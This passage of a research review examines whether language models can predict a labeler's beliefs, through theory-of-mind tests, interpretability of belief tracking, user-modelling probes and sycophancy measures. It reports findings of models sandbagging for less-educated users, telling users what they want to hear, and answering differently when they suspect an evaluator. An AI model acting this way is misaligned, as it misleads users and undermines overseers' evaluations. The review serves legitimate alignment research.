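| Whether a teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 99.7% (naming the false belief) | 97% |
| Whether the model's own information may be out of date | 53% | 62% | 92% |

The models could almost always name a teammate's false belief, but often acted as though they didn't know whether the teammate was right. A common mistake was paying to tell the teammate something the teammate already believed. The models followed the rules well when they had the list, so the rules were not the main problem. They apparently worked out the beliefs well enough to answer a direct question, but not in a form they could readily use to choose a move.

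The models' poor judgment of their own knowledge could matter when a labeler knows more than the model. To predict what that labeler believes, the model has to allow for facts it does not know.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a harder task, making characters hold particular beliefs. A model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. It can move characters in and out of rooms and move or change objects, but it can't tell anyone anything, so it has to plan who sees what and in which order. Some goals involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, and some tasks combine two or three goals that must all be met at the end.

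Six models attempted 600 tasks each. Forty people, who had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind, did 15 each through a click-and-drag interface. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, although its performance varied more with the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from people. Tasks that involved creating a false belief were harder for both people and models than tasks with only true beliefs.

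Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions about a story in which the goal had already been met. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. The objection that models can answer but not act is therefore fair for many models, but it looks much weaker for the strongest ones, especially when they can reason in writing.

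A player can do well in a game without an accurate picture of the opponent. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play an "employee" who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an "employer" chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that anticipated how the employee would react to its choices. GPT-5 scored about as well as people did. Three other models scored lower than people, but all three improved when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1 rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points a round, which matched the human players.

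GPT-4.1 also predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's model did not, yet its payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted worse than chance, and its payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Making a prediction evidently improved how these two models played, even though their predictions were no better than chance. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its play to how far ahead its opponent was reasoning, and it outperformed people. These opponents were also programs, which make choices in more regular patterns than people do.

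### Beliefs that change

A label records what the labeler believed at the time, even if they later change their mind. If an engineer approves some code on Monday and learns about a bug on Tuesday, a model predicting Monday's label must not use what the engineer learned on Tuesday.

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether models could distinguish a character's earlier beliefs from current ones. They generated conversations in which a character changes a belief at a planned point. In one, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for the same day and learns from the manager that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The questions ask what Alex believed before the change, what Alex believes now and when the belief changed.

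Six models answered 5,794 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Overall accuracy ranged from 35.7% for the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, to 63.3% for Llama 3.3-70B. Both large and small models were much better at identifying a character's current belief than an earlier one. Nguyen and colleagues compare this pattern to human memory, in which newer information can make older information harder to recall.

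The six did not include any of the leading models of 2026, which might do better. But Ackerman found a related weakness in newer models. For models that acted without written reasoning, adding irrelevant events to the game had no consistent effect, but adding more changes in what the players knew or believed reduced accuracy. This is some evidence that the models were keeping track of beliefs, since those changes would be less likely to reduce the accuracy of a model that only matched surface patterns.

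### What passing shows about predicting a labeler

A model that completes the popcorn story has to say what Sam would conclude from a misleading label, even though the story states what is in the bag. A human simulator in the SmartVault faces the same kind of problem when a photograph covers the camera lens. Models that pass can therefore infer what someone would believe from the evidence they have, even when the belief is false, which is one of the things that predicting a labeler requires. The mechanism doesn't matter for predicting labels as long as the answers are right, and it need not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces part of it to a general ability to detect when a representation doesn't match the world.

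The stories usually state what evidence each character had. Even GPT-5 made mistakes when it had to work out what a character would notice, as with the flower on the suitcase.

Nor do the stories test whether a model can predict a particular person's mistakes, since almost anyone who read Sam's label would expect chocolate.

The characters are also wrong mainly because they lack a fact. John would have known where the cat was if he had seen Mark move it. But people can be wrong even when they have the relevant facts, as when an engineer reads a faulty line and still approves the code.

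## How a model computes a character's false belief

Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves. While she is away, Bob drives the truck to Juniper Lane. A model that correctly predicts that Alice will go back to Elm Avenue might have memorized stories with this plot. It might instead have a mechanism for tracking what people believe, or a more general ability to keep two versions of a fact separate. Any of these would let the model pass a standard false-belief test, but they would not be equally useful for predicting what labelers believe. Memorized stories, for example, would not help it work out what an engineer thinks of some code.

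Sahin and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open-weight model from Alibaba. The model has 48 layers, each with 40 *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. The researchers measured how much each of the 1,920 heads affects the model's answer.

### Patching one head at a time

The experiment uses matching prompts about beliefs, photographs and computer code. In the belief stories, Alice either sees a truck move or doesn't. In the photograph stories, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the model has to answer where the photograph shows it. In the code prompts, a few lines of Python create `b` from a list `a` and then change `a`, and the model has to give a value from `b`. With `b = a.copy()`, `b` is a separate copy that keeps the old values. With `b = a`, `b`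 is only a second name for the same list, so it changes too.

A belief, a photograph and a stored list can all fail to match what they represent, but only the belief involves a mind. Neuroscientists have made a similar comparison in people and found a brain region that responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. They usually take this as a sign that part of the brain is specialized for thinking about minds.

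To test a head, Sahin and colleagues ran the model on a *source* prompt and recorded the head's output at the end of the prompt. They then ran the model on a *target* prompt and replaced the head's output with the recorded one, a technique called *patching*. If the head carries the information that differs between the two prompts, patching should shift the model's answer in a predictable direction.

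| What differs | Source prompt | Target prompt | Patching should favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence only | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Truck moves from Juniper to Elm, Alice sees it (answer: Elm) | Juniper |
| Answer only | Truck moves from Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it (answer: Juniper) | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Juniper |
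| Both | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper, Alice sees it (answer: Juniper) | Elm |

When the two prompts differ only in divergence, they have the same correct answer, so a head that carried just the words "Elm Avenue" would not change the model's answer. A head that signals divergence should make the model treat Alice as if she had missed the move. The model should then favor Juniper Lane, the truck's original location in the target story, even though that is not the correct answer to either prompt.

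The researchers measured the shift in *logits*, the scores a model gives possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. Let *f*(*y*) be the logit for answer *y* on the unpatched target prompt, and *f**(*y*) the logit after patching. If *c* is the answer that patching should favor and *t* is the target prompt's correct answer, the head's *causal mediation score* is

*s* = [*f**(*c*) − *f**(*t*)] − [*f*(*c*) − *f*(*t*)].

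The score is how far patching that one head moves the model's preference from the correct answer toward the predicted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patching reduces the lead of the correct answer, "Elm", over the predicted answer, "Juniper", from 6 logits to 2. The score is then 6 − 2 = 4.

### Divergence first, then the answer

The heads that mattered when only divergence differed were mostly in layers 29 to 35, while those that mattered when only the answer differed were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two groups shared only five heads in the belief stories. The model apparently first computes whether Alice's belief is out of date, then retrieves the old or current location accordingly.

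If so, changing both things at once should have roughly the combined effect of changing each separately. Sahin and colleagues added each head's divergence-only score to its answer-only score and compared the sum with the head's score when both differed. The sums correlated with the combined scores at 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. They found the same order of layers in Google's Gemma-2-27B-it, where the sums correlated with the combined scores at 0.99.

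Mostly the same heads registered divergence when the prompt contained no believer. Their divergence scores on belief stories correlated at 0.87 with their scores on code and at 0.76 with their scores on photographs. The same heads could still carry a different signal in each case, so the researchers tried moving the signal from one kind of prompt to another. For 22 divergence heads, they computed the difference in each head's average output between diverged and undiverged prompts. They then steered the heads along these directions while the model processed belief stories.

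Directions taken from photograph prompts shifted the model toward the other location by 23.2 logits more than random directions of the same size. Directions from the belief stories themselves shifted it by 20.9 logits, and directions from code by 15.6. Assigning the directions to the wrong heads among the 22 had almost no effect. Other transfers were weaker. For example, belief directions had only 36% of the effect of code directions on code prompts.

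Memorizing false-belief stories would not explain why a model uses the same heads for Python lists. But Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out additional machinery used only for beliefs. They used three story templates and one code template, each with a single change and two possible answers, and ran the steering experiments only on Qwen. In every belief and photograph story, the outdated answer is also the first place mentioned, so the heads might only be picking out whichever place comes first. When the researchers held the answer's position fixed in code prompts, patching kept about 90% or more of its effect. That makes the word-order explanation less likely, though they did not run the same check on the belief stories.

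### How the model looks up the answer

To answer a question about a story with several characters and objects, a model must find the right detail among many. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this search, mainly in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and someone asks what Carla believes the cup contains. As the model reads the story, it tags each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and the cup next to the drink's own tag. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their tags to find the tag "second drink", which it then uses to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a *lookback*.

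To distinguish the tag for a drink's position in the story from the drink's name, researchers patched in activations from a second story, in which Carla comes first and her cup holds tea. Patching late layers, after the model had fetched the name, changed its answer about the original story from "coffee" to "tea". Patching somewhat earlier layers changed the answer to "beer". Beer was the first drink in the original story but wasn't the correct answer to either story's question, so those layers must have carried the tag "first drink" rather than a drink's name. When a story stated that one character could observe the other, the model used a similar lookback to add what the observer had seen to that character's beliefs.

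Sahin and colleagues suggest that their divergence signal determines whether a search like this fetches the stored value or the current one. When they subtracted the signal from false-belief prompts, the answer-fetching heads attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one. This change in attention accounts for only part of the edit's effect. With the edit still in place, restoring those heads' original search signals undid 21% of the shift in the model's preference on false-belief prompts and 58% on true-belief prompts. The edit switched the model's top answer to the other location on only 5% of false-belief prompts and 31% of true-belief prompts.

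*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found a cleaner switch in several open-weight models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, using simpler prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." One small part of the activations holds the color, and it works in much the same way for questions about Anna's belief and questions about the real cup. Another part, at the end of the question, selects which of the two colors the model reads out. When the researchers copied this selector from a prompt about a different object in a different color, the model always switched between the believed color and the real one, and it never gave the color from the other prompt.

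*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion paper on models with about 3 billion parameters, reports that the models also use a similar selector for paintings, the past and hypothetical situations. A selector trained on one of these contexts largely controlled the others, and belief was no exception. This supports the view that belief tracking relies on general mechanisms.

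Some heads do look more specialized. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments on other models, including Pythia-1B, a small open research model. The prompts state a person's false belief, such as James's belief that antibiotics treat malaria. Switching off a single head cut the model's accuracy about such beliefs from 86% to 34%, while its accuracy about the facts fell only from 78% to 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy about the facts to 21% and raised accuracy about the beliefs to 100%. However, the experiment compared only beliefs with facts, so the first head might be just as important for answering questions about what an old photograph shows, which can also differ from the current facts.

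### What a probe can show

Several earlier studies relied on probes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true, but only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers could predict whether Noor believed it, with over 80% accuracy.

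Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, ran similar tests on 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Probes for the facts were close to perfect even in small models. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B, and their accuracy usually fell when the researchers added random words or an irrelevant statement to the prompt. To check that the probes were not just fitting noise, the researchers also trained probes on shuffled labels, which did no better than chance. All these models are old, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

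A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a belief, but not that the model uses that information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats information and use as separate requirements, and proposes testing use by changing the representation and checking whether the model's behavior changes. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) reports that large models meet both requirements for what the models themselves treat as true.

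A direction that a probe uses to read a character's belief may not improve the model's answers when used for steering. Mistral answered only 33% of Zhu and colleagues' false-belief questions correctly, and steering it along the direction a probe had learned for the character's belief didn't help (30%). Steering along a direction for "the character believes this and it is false" raised accuracy to 66%, but lowered accuracy on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. This second direction marks a difference between belief and reality, much like the divergence signal in Qwen. Bortoletto and colleagues got larger gains with a different steering method, which raised the accuracy of the chat version of Llama-2-13B on false-belief questions from 56% to 94%.

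Steele and colleagues show that a probe can mislead researchers even when it is perfectly accurate. At the word for the color, their probe always correctly classified the color as the believed one or the real one. But when they changed the part of the activations that held the color at that word, the model's answers about belief and reality changed in the same way. The choice between the two happened later, at the question, whereas someone relying on the probe would have looked for it at the color word.

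Interventions can also mislead, because an edit can push a network into a state that ordinary text would never produce, and its answer then reveals little about how it normally works. Steele and colleagues therefore also removed the selector while the model processed unedited prompts. In OLMo-2-7B, an open research model, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, whereas removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model normally relies on the selector.

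Similarly, in honesty training, a probe could find the labeler's belief in a reporter's activations even if the reporter doesn't use that belief to answer questions. To show that the reporter is a human simulator, researchers would have to change the belief inside the network and see whether the reporter's answers changed to match.

### From a missed event to a labeler's mistake

A human simulator could rely largely on a general mechanism for outdated representations. With the SmartVault's camera covered, a reporter that knew very little about the owner's mind could still give the owner's mistaken answer by reporting what the footage shows instead of what the predictor has worked out. If larger models also have a small switch between belief and reality, honesty training might only have to change which of two available answers the reporter gives, since it wouldn't have to build the human simulator's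 answer from scratch.

The reporter wouldn't need to know where the labeler is wrong. A copied list can differ from the original in one place and still match it at the entry being asked about. The divergence heads in Qwen mainly tracked whether the list was a separate copy that had diverged, and there was no clear sign that they also tracked whether that entry differed. A human simulator could similarly use the labeler's version of the facts every time, whether or not it is right.

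However, all these false-belief prompts contain the character's wrong answer, so the model only has to pick it out of the text. Elm Avenue is in the story about Alice, and blue is in the sentence about Anna's cup. Even when Steele and colleagues left the belief for the model to infer, the text gave the color that the character had seen. Changing which of two painters the character had watched changed the model's answer 99% of the time.

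Many human mistakes don't come from outdated information. When an engineer approves a faulty line of code, the model has no outdated version of the code to retrieve. When a student averages 30 and 60 km/h, the wrong answer, 45, appears nowhere in the problem. Sahin and colleagues expect their findings to extend to other theory-of-mind tasks only where success depends on tracking a difference between two states of affairs.

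There is some evidence that models also represent beliefs that rest on a person's background. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B in the roles of ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. It compared false statements that each person would have believed with false statements on the same topics that they would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have believed that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether. When a prompt told the model to play one of these people, a probe for truth rated the falsehoods that person would have believed as less false than the others, relative to its ratings without the role. This held for all 15 roles.

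The model's activations thus reflected which errors suited the person, even though no one in the prompt had missed anything. But another AI model wrote the statements, and the errors were typical of whole eras. The result also comes from a probe, so it doesn't show how the model produces such beliefs when it answers.

A general selector could make the model answer from someone else's point of view, while other parts of the network use knowledge of people to work out what that person thinks. To test this, researchers could pair a prompt about a student who averages the two speeds with one about a student who uses the right method, then patch the divergence heads from the first prompt into the second. If the answer moved from 40 toward 45, those heads would matter for misconceptions as well as missed events.

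## What models infer about the person asking

The story about Alice states what she saw, but a model has to infer from the conversation what a user knows or believes. Researchers use the term *user model* for the information a model holds internally about the person it is talking to.

If the user's ratings serve as training labels, a model of the user is also a model of a labeler. It would help a human simulator only if it could be used to infer what the user believes about the question from traits such as age or education. Most research so far is about the traits themselves.

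### Finding a user model

Researchers usually start with conversations where they know the user's traits. They train a probe to predict those traits from the model's activations, then steer the model along the direction the probe learned and check whether its answers change.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to predict users' demographics from the activations of the chat version of Llama-2-13B, which is now an old model. They had no suitable conversations with real people, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write conversations for users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained one set of probes on the activations at its last word. They trained a second set on the activations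 at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence.

To test steering, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model to answer as if for each of two contrasting kinds of user, then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the users. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
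|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, with the added sentence | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Probe accuracy, without it | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success, with the added sentence | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, without it | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

When someone asked about getting to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues steered it toward a user of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A user model can therefore change what a language model presents as fact, as well as its tone, though nothing suggests that poorer users believe there are no direct flights to Hawaii.

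The accuracy figures come from imaginary users, but Chen and colleagues also had 19 people talk to the model while a dashboard displayed its guesses about them. Average accuracy rose from about 55% to 80% as the conversations went on, according to *Language Models Model Us* (2024). In a separate experiment described in that post, GPT-3.5 read about 300 words from people's dating profiles. It guessed the author's gender correctly 86% of the time and their college education 79% of the time. It guessed sexual orientation correctly 67% of the time, well below the 93% achievable by guessing only from how common each orientation was.

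### Names and jobs

When a language model plays a male user, it tends to talk about stereotypically male things, so a probe trained on such conversations may learn to recognize topics rather than gender. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) instead trained their probes on conversations in which users stated their traits outright. One message reads "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". The neighbor is mentioned so that the probe learns to distinguish the user from other people in the conversation. They used four open-weight models: Mistral's Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and the small OLMo2-1B.

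They then applied the same probes to users who gave only a name. Given one first name common among men and one common among women, the probe on Magistral ranked the pair correctly 98.9% of the time. For pairs of last names, one most common among Black Americans and the other among White Americans, it was correct 98.4% of the time.

The probes also picked up gender from occupations. In the three larger models, they read users as more female when their jobs had a higher share of women in the United States, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87. Readings of social class followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70. OLMo's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could check where its associations might come from. Its gender readings for occupations correlated at 0.80 with the share of women among people described in those jobs in the training text.

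Some of this information affects models' answers. Steering a model along its direction for race shifted its guess about where the user's parents came from between Nigeria and France. GPT-5, whose activations outsiders can't read, refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more information. But when GPT-5 had to choose between two occupations and the prompt included a memory of the user's favorite sports, it picked the stereotypically male occupation 83% of the time if the sports were associated with men and 63% of the time if they were associated with women.

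### Beyond demographics

A model's answers depend on its impression of the user, which can be wrong. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore try to recover that impression in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research organization Transluce. They define a model's *revealed belief* about a user as the trait that its answers assume. If a user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

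Choi and colleagues collected examples in which a model's answers revealed a clear belief about the user, across dozens of traits. They used these examples to fine-tune a copy of the model, the *decoder*, to answer questions in ordinary English about the original model's activations. Unlike a probe, the decoder can answer questions about traits that were not in its training data. When the researchers increased the activity of neurons linked to France in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's answers shifted toward treating the user as French. The decoder's reports shifted the same way, although the decoder had never been trained on such edits.

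In principle, one could ask a decoder whether the model believes the user knows a particular fact, and Choi and colleagues give this as an example of a trait. But their tests cover gender, country, occupation, religion and similar traits. On real conversations, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time. It matched the user's actual gender only 61% of the time, and asking the model directly gave 56%.

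The 13 traits in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) come closer to what a human simulator would need. They include how much the user trusts AI, whether the user prefers anecdotes or empirical evidence, and whether the user wants the truth or confirmation of an existing view. These three would help predict how someone judges evidence, though none is a belief about a particular question.

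For each of about 58,000 conversations, the researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it gives each option. They then compress the model's activations at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers and insert these into a second copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation. They train the compression until the second copy gives the same answers about the user as the first.

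Steering with the compressed numbers changed 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the chosen trait, compared with 21% for steering the full activations and 13% for a random change. It also changed 37% of the answers about other traits, so the edits were far from precise. In another experiment, Holmov and colleagues steered the model toward seeing the user as well-intentioned, and its refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%.

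Whether the model estimates all these traits separately is less clear. The directions for good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means the same direction), so the model may have little more than a single scale from hostile to friendly. More than half of the conversations were adversarial prompts, which could have made these traits correlate. Holmov and colleagues also treated the model's own answers as correct, so their results don't show whether users the model marked as seeking confirmation were really seeking it.

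These experiments with activations all used small or mid-sized models. Anthropic provides some evidence on larger ones. Its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a 2026 method that trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. When applied to three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, the method revealed user traits such as gender.

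### Answers that depend on who is asking

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on the user's identity by putting a model-written biography of an imaginary user before each question. *When Large Language Models contradict humans* (2023) lists three sets of questions: 32 about language research combined with 32 identities, 109 about philosophy with 9 identities, and 17 about politics with 58. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, models tended to tell users what people with their politics and background would probably want to hear. They could also give worse answers to users who seemed less educated, which Perez and colleagues called *sandbagging*.

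These biographies gave the user's position on topics as well as their identity, so matching the user's view may have taken little inference. Later tests give the model less information. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's answers followed the political views it could infer from a persona, in patterns that fit Republican and Democratic voters.

Whether a model treats groups of users differently depends heavily on how it learns about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. The models then judged medical claims, gave legal and salary advice, and wrote about political issues, among other tasks. With eight sets of questions and three traits, each kind of cue had 24 chances to produce a significant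 difference between groups of users. Stating the trait in the user's message did so in 20 cases. Including an earlier conversation by a real person from the group did so in 9, and putting a name in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) did so in 1.

Names carried a lot of information about gender and race in the activations that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined, but they hardly affected the answers here. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that a model can register a trait without using it in its answers. Political questions were among the least affected. A real conversation made a difference in 9 cases, and another cue produced exactly the same differences between groups in only 2 of them.

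Not every difference in a model's answers reflects a prediction of what the user believes. When a message stated the user's age, models recommended medical attention to older users over 10 percentage points more often than to younger ones. This difference could simply reflect an assumption that older people have more health problems.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and asked five models to recommend five films. Hints associated with White users had no significant effect on any model, but hints associated with Black users changed every model's recommendations. The more these hints changed a model's activations in a given conversation, the more its recommendations changed, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.82. Removing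 the direction of that change from the activations while the model wrote its answer could suppress the effect, often better than telling the model to ignore demographics.

The strongest current models also respond differently to particular people. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude the names, email addresses and professional backgrounds of 280 supposed users, a quarter of them well-known people in AI. None of the tasks depended on who was asking. In one task, the model chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would act that way. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence was 5 percentage points lower than with ordinary users.

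Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell than with ordinary users in 22 of them, and the difference was significant in 16. The latest Claude and GPT models almost never mentioned the user in their written reasoning. Describing an unknown user as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behavior also lowered confidence, but that effect shrank much more than the Askell effect when the researchers switched reasoning off.

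These models evidently contain information about specific people that affects their answers. This doesn't show that they predicted those people's beliefs. Nobody asked Askell how confident she thought Claude should be, so we can't tell whether its answers moved toward her view.

### Stereotypes and leading questions

To infer accurately who a user is, a model should give more weight to what the user says about themselves than to their hobbies. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B do this, using 14,000 conversations built from templates. For example, a user introduces himself as a man and then asks about clothing design and other interests stereotypically associated with women.

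Stereotypes could have a large effect when users said nothing about their identity. After six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with Asian people, a probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral rounds. In Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked directly for the user's race, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user in one of the Asian-stereotyped conversations asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

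The effect shrank but did not disappear when users stated their identity at the start. The probe on Llama still read the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where users had stated their gender. When users had told Gemma they were white, the probe read the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. Steering a model toward the stated identity largely corrected these errors. The models are all small, and stronger ones may do better. A reporter with this weakness would keep predicting the beliefs of a typical member of the wrong group even after the labeler had corrected it.

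The test itself could also have produced some of the probe results. Before reading the activations, Neplenbroek and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, added a sentence that began "I think the" and named the trait. This prompts the model to guess the trait, which it might not have done while answering the user. The second set of probes in the dashboard study reduces this concern, because they worked without the sentence and were better for steering. Other prompts are plainly leading. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whoever the user was.

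Tests that use explicit statements can also overstate how well a model infers traits from ordinary conversation. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages in which users stated their traits, and scored the probes with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight. On Llama, the probes scored 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.70 on both. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes did generalize from explicit statements to names and jobs, but a name is a much clearer cue than anything in most ordinary conversations. A near-perfect score on users who state their traits is therefore weak evidence that a model can infer the traits of a labeler who doesn't state them.

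### From a trait to a belief

Correctly inferring a person's trait is not enough to predict what that person believes. If 70% of one group and 30% of another believe some claim, a model that knows which group each person belongs to and always predicts the majority view will be right 70% of the time. It can reach that accuracy without distinguishing between people in the same group, and it will be wrong about everyone who disagrees with their group's majority.

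It also has to identify the group. Suppose it does so correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes have nothing to do with who believes the claim. Its accuracy is then

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

If it identified the group only 61% of the time, as often as Transluce's decoder matched real users' gender, it would be right roughly 54% of the time.

Many errors are uncommon even in the group most prone to them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of people without a degree make a certain mistake, compared with 10% of people with one. Education is then a very good clue, since people without a degree are three times as likely to make the mistake. But a reporter that gave the false answer for everyone without a degree would be wrong about 70% of them, so it could only use the clue to lower its confidence.

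Demographic information is more useful when many people supply the labels and most of them share a mistake. The reporter can copy that mistake without knowing who wrote which label, so stereotypes may be enough to partly predict the labels. They are much less useful for predicting one person's mistakes, since two engineers of the same age, gender and education can miss different bugs.

Average results cannot distinguish these cases. The probes that tracked the share of women in each occupation would tend to classify a male nurse as a woman, but their outputs would still correlate well with the workforce statistics. ChatGPT's answers could match the views of the typical Republican voter and still be wrong about a Republican whose top priority is climate action.

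A better test is to ask the people themselves. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), a model wrote explanations of political topics with or without access to participants' earlier conversations, and the participants rated how closely each explanation reflected their views. Researchers can also separate a person's politics from their position on a single question. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) uses simulated users with five political orientations and three levels of expertise, and in one setting assigns each user a position to argue for, regardless of their politics. A user from the radical right may then argue for a left-wing policy, and a model that inferred the user's position from their politics alone would get it wrong.

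## Answers that shift toward a user's stated view

When users say what they think, a model doesn't have to infer it from their age or politics. Many researchers therefore put an opinion in the prompt and measure whether the model's answer moves toward it. If the model adopts a false opinion, it has given the answer a human simulator would give, but it may have done so for reasons that don't involve predicting anything.

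### Measuring the shift

A model that agrees with a user might have given the same answer anyway, so agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, therefore define sycophancy as the change in a model's answer caused by the user stating a belief. They compare the answer to each question with the answer to a matched version that leaves the belief out.

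Even that change may be reasonable, since another person's opinion is some evidence about the answer. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, allow for this by adding a version in which a third party holds the opinion. The total shift then has two parts:

P(user's view) − P(no view) = [P(third party's view) − P(no view)] + [P(user's view) − P(third party's view)].

Each *P* is the probability that the model gives to the same answer. The first bracket is the effect of anyone endorsing that answer, and the second is the extra effect of the user endorsing it.

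In an invented example, a model estimates the chance that a negotiation will end in a deal. Its estimate is 20% when the prompt includes no one's opinion, 35% when the prompt adds that Emma believes there will be a deal, and 45% when it adds instead that the user believes this. The user's opinion raises the estimate by 25 percentage points and Emma's raises it by 15, so 10 points of the shift are specific to the user.

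Atwell and colleagues measure these changes in *log odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a rise from 1% to 2% is a much bigger change in belief than a rise from 50% to 51%. In the example, Emma's opinion raises the log odds by 0.77, from −1.39 to −0.62, and making it the user's opinion raises them by another 0.42, to −0.20.

Six small or inexpensive models gave estimates on questions with no certain answer, such as how a conversation would end or whether an action was moral. All six moved further toward a view when the user held it than when a third party did. In Llama 3.2 1B, this extra effect was 1.16 in log-odds, enough to move an estimate from 50% to 76%. In GPT-4o mini, it was only 0.075, enough to move an estimate from 50% to 52%, and a third party's opinion alone had more than four times that effect. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect of a third party's opinion and the extra effect of the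 user holding it were both small and about equal.

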